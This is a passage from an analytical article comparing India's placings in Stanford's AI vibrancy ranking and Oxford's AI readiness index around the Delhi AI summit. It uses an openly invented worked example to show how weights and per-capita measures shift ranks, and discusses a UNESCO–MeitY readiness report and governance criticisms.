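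The Wire also points out that India, despite its skilled workers, has fewer AI researchers than Britain or France and mostly adopts foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other products build on, instead of creating them. Modi's goal was to be in the top three for creation, and a country can come third in Stanford's ranking without meeting that goal.

Mathias and Bhagowati say that the Stanford ranking reflects India's digital infrastructure and startups as well as its talent. Earlier Stanford findings were less favourable on infrastructure and startups. Entrepreneur India's *Stanford Flags Key Gaps in India's AI Journey Despite Rapid Growth* reported only 74 new Indian AI startups, against 116 in Britain and over 1,070 in the United States. It also said that infrastructure, governance and policy implementation lowered India's rank. If that is still true, the two indices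 differ less on India's weaknesses than their headline ranks suggest.

The Stanford ranking is also hard to compare across years. Outlook Business reports that India rose from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, but the earlier edition, which Entrepreneur India covered, had ranked India fourth for 2023. Stanford apparently recalculated the 2023 ranking, so India's rise now appears as four places instead of one.

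### A worked example

A country can easily be third in one ranking and 27th in another without either ranking being wrong. In an example with invented numbers, the only serious contenders are two giant countries, a populous country called Largeland and 24 small rich countries. Both rankings use each country's number of AI specialists and a score out of 100 for the quality of its AI rules.

| | Each giant | Largeland | Each small country |
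|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 300 million | 1 billion | 10 million |
| AI specialists | 600,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Specialists per million people | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Mark for rules | 80 | 60 | 85 |
| "Vibrancy" score | 96 | 39 | 18 |
| "Readiness" score | 90 | 35 | 68 |

The vibrancy score gives 80% of the weight to a country's total number of specialists and 20% to its rules. The country with the most specialists gets 100 points for them. Largeland has a third as many, so it gets 33. It gets 60 for its rules, so its overall score is 80% of 33 plus 20% of 60, or 39. Largeland comes third, well behind the giants but ahead of all the small countries.

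The readiness score gives equal weight to specialists per million people and to rules. Largeland has a tenth as many specialists per million people as the two giants, so it gets 10 points on that measure. It gets 60 for its rules, for a readiness score of 35. The two giants and all 24 small countries now score higher, so Largeland ranks 27th.

Changing one choice at a time shows how much each matters:

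- Population: if the readiness score used total specialists but kept its equal weights, Largeland would have 47 points and each small country 43. Largeland would jump to third.
- Weights: if total specialists then counted for only 20% and the rules for 80%, the small countries would lead by 68 to 55. Largeland would be 27th again.
- Indicators: if the ranking dropped the rules altogether and counted only total specialists, Largeland would have 33 points to the small countries' 2, and would return to third.

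The real indices are far more complicated, but they differ in similar ways. Several of Stanford's measures are national totals, such as research papers, patents and major AI models, which favour large countries. Much of the Oxford index concerns plans, laws and public services, where a tiny state can do just as well. Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, came 21st on that index, six places above India.

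### The assessment without a rank

On the first day of the summit, UNESCO and MeitY launched a third assessment of India's readiness, the *India Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*. UNESCO (2026) describes it as a study of the country's preparedness for ethical, human-centred AI. It does not rank India against other countries. The researchers consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society over eighteen months, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*.

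The report credits India with about 16% of the world's AI talent, more than 86,000 AI-related patent filings since 2010, and progress on multilingual AI and digital public services. The talent figure must use a broad definition if India also has fewer AI researchers than France. The high number of patent filings is consistent with NITI Aayog's finding that India's share of granted AI patents had fallen.

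The report calls for stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to stop AI from widening social inequality. It also recommends improving access to high-quality data, building public trust, and preparing workers for economic change.

This supports Mathias and Bhagowati's argument better than either ranking does. It is specific about what India lacks, and it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's prejudice because MeitY, the ministry that organised the summit, helped to launch it. MeitY deserves some credit for publishing it that week. But the New Delhi Declaration, which MeitY was promoting at the same time, contains nothing about stronger legal frameworks.

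### What 27th place says about the summit

The Oxford index does not measure whether a country has the venue, diplomatic influence and workable programme a host needs, so India's rank does not show that it was unfit to host. The earlier hosts ranked higher, with France second, Britain third and South Korea fifth. But Switzerland, which will host in 2027, came 26th, with a total only about 0.4 points above India's, and critics of the Geneva plans have complained about visas and prices, not Swiss readiness for AI.

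The rank also cannot show whether the summit succeeded, because Iida and colleagues finished their work before it began. They called the upcoming summit "an important milestone" for India. They have invited governments to send evidence for the 2026 edition, the first that could take account of anything agreed in Delhi. They also plan to refine the method again, which will make India's next rank harder to compare with 27th place.

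The governance score is more relevant to the summit's critics. Amnesty International and others complained that India was promoting AI abroad without adequately protecting people at home. India's 76th place on governance is consistent with that complaint, but it is only indirect evidence. The Pioneer's *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India* argues that such rankings leave out whether people can appeal against an automated decision, whether officials can reverse it and who is accountable for it. That is a little unfair to the Oxford index, which is meant to cover people's rights, but Amnesty's investigation in Telangana is much stronger evidence than any national score.

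The near-perfect policy score needs similar caution, because plans and budgets are easier to produce than results. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI ecosystem* reports that the government had paid out less than 4% of its approved AI budget in two years. If that budget is the $1.3 billion that Iida and colleagues praise, the government had paid out at most about $50 million. In October 2026, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* also found that India's domestic computing capacity was badly underused, despite subsidised prices.

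India therefore has little to gain in the Oxford index from another strategy or declaration. At the apparent weights, raising its policy score from 96 to 100 would add 0.4 points to its total, just enough to tie with Switzerland. Matching Estonia's governance score of 90 would add almost four points and, if other countries' scores stayed the same, lift India to 18th.
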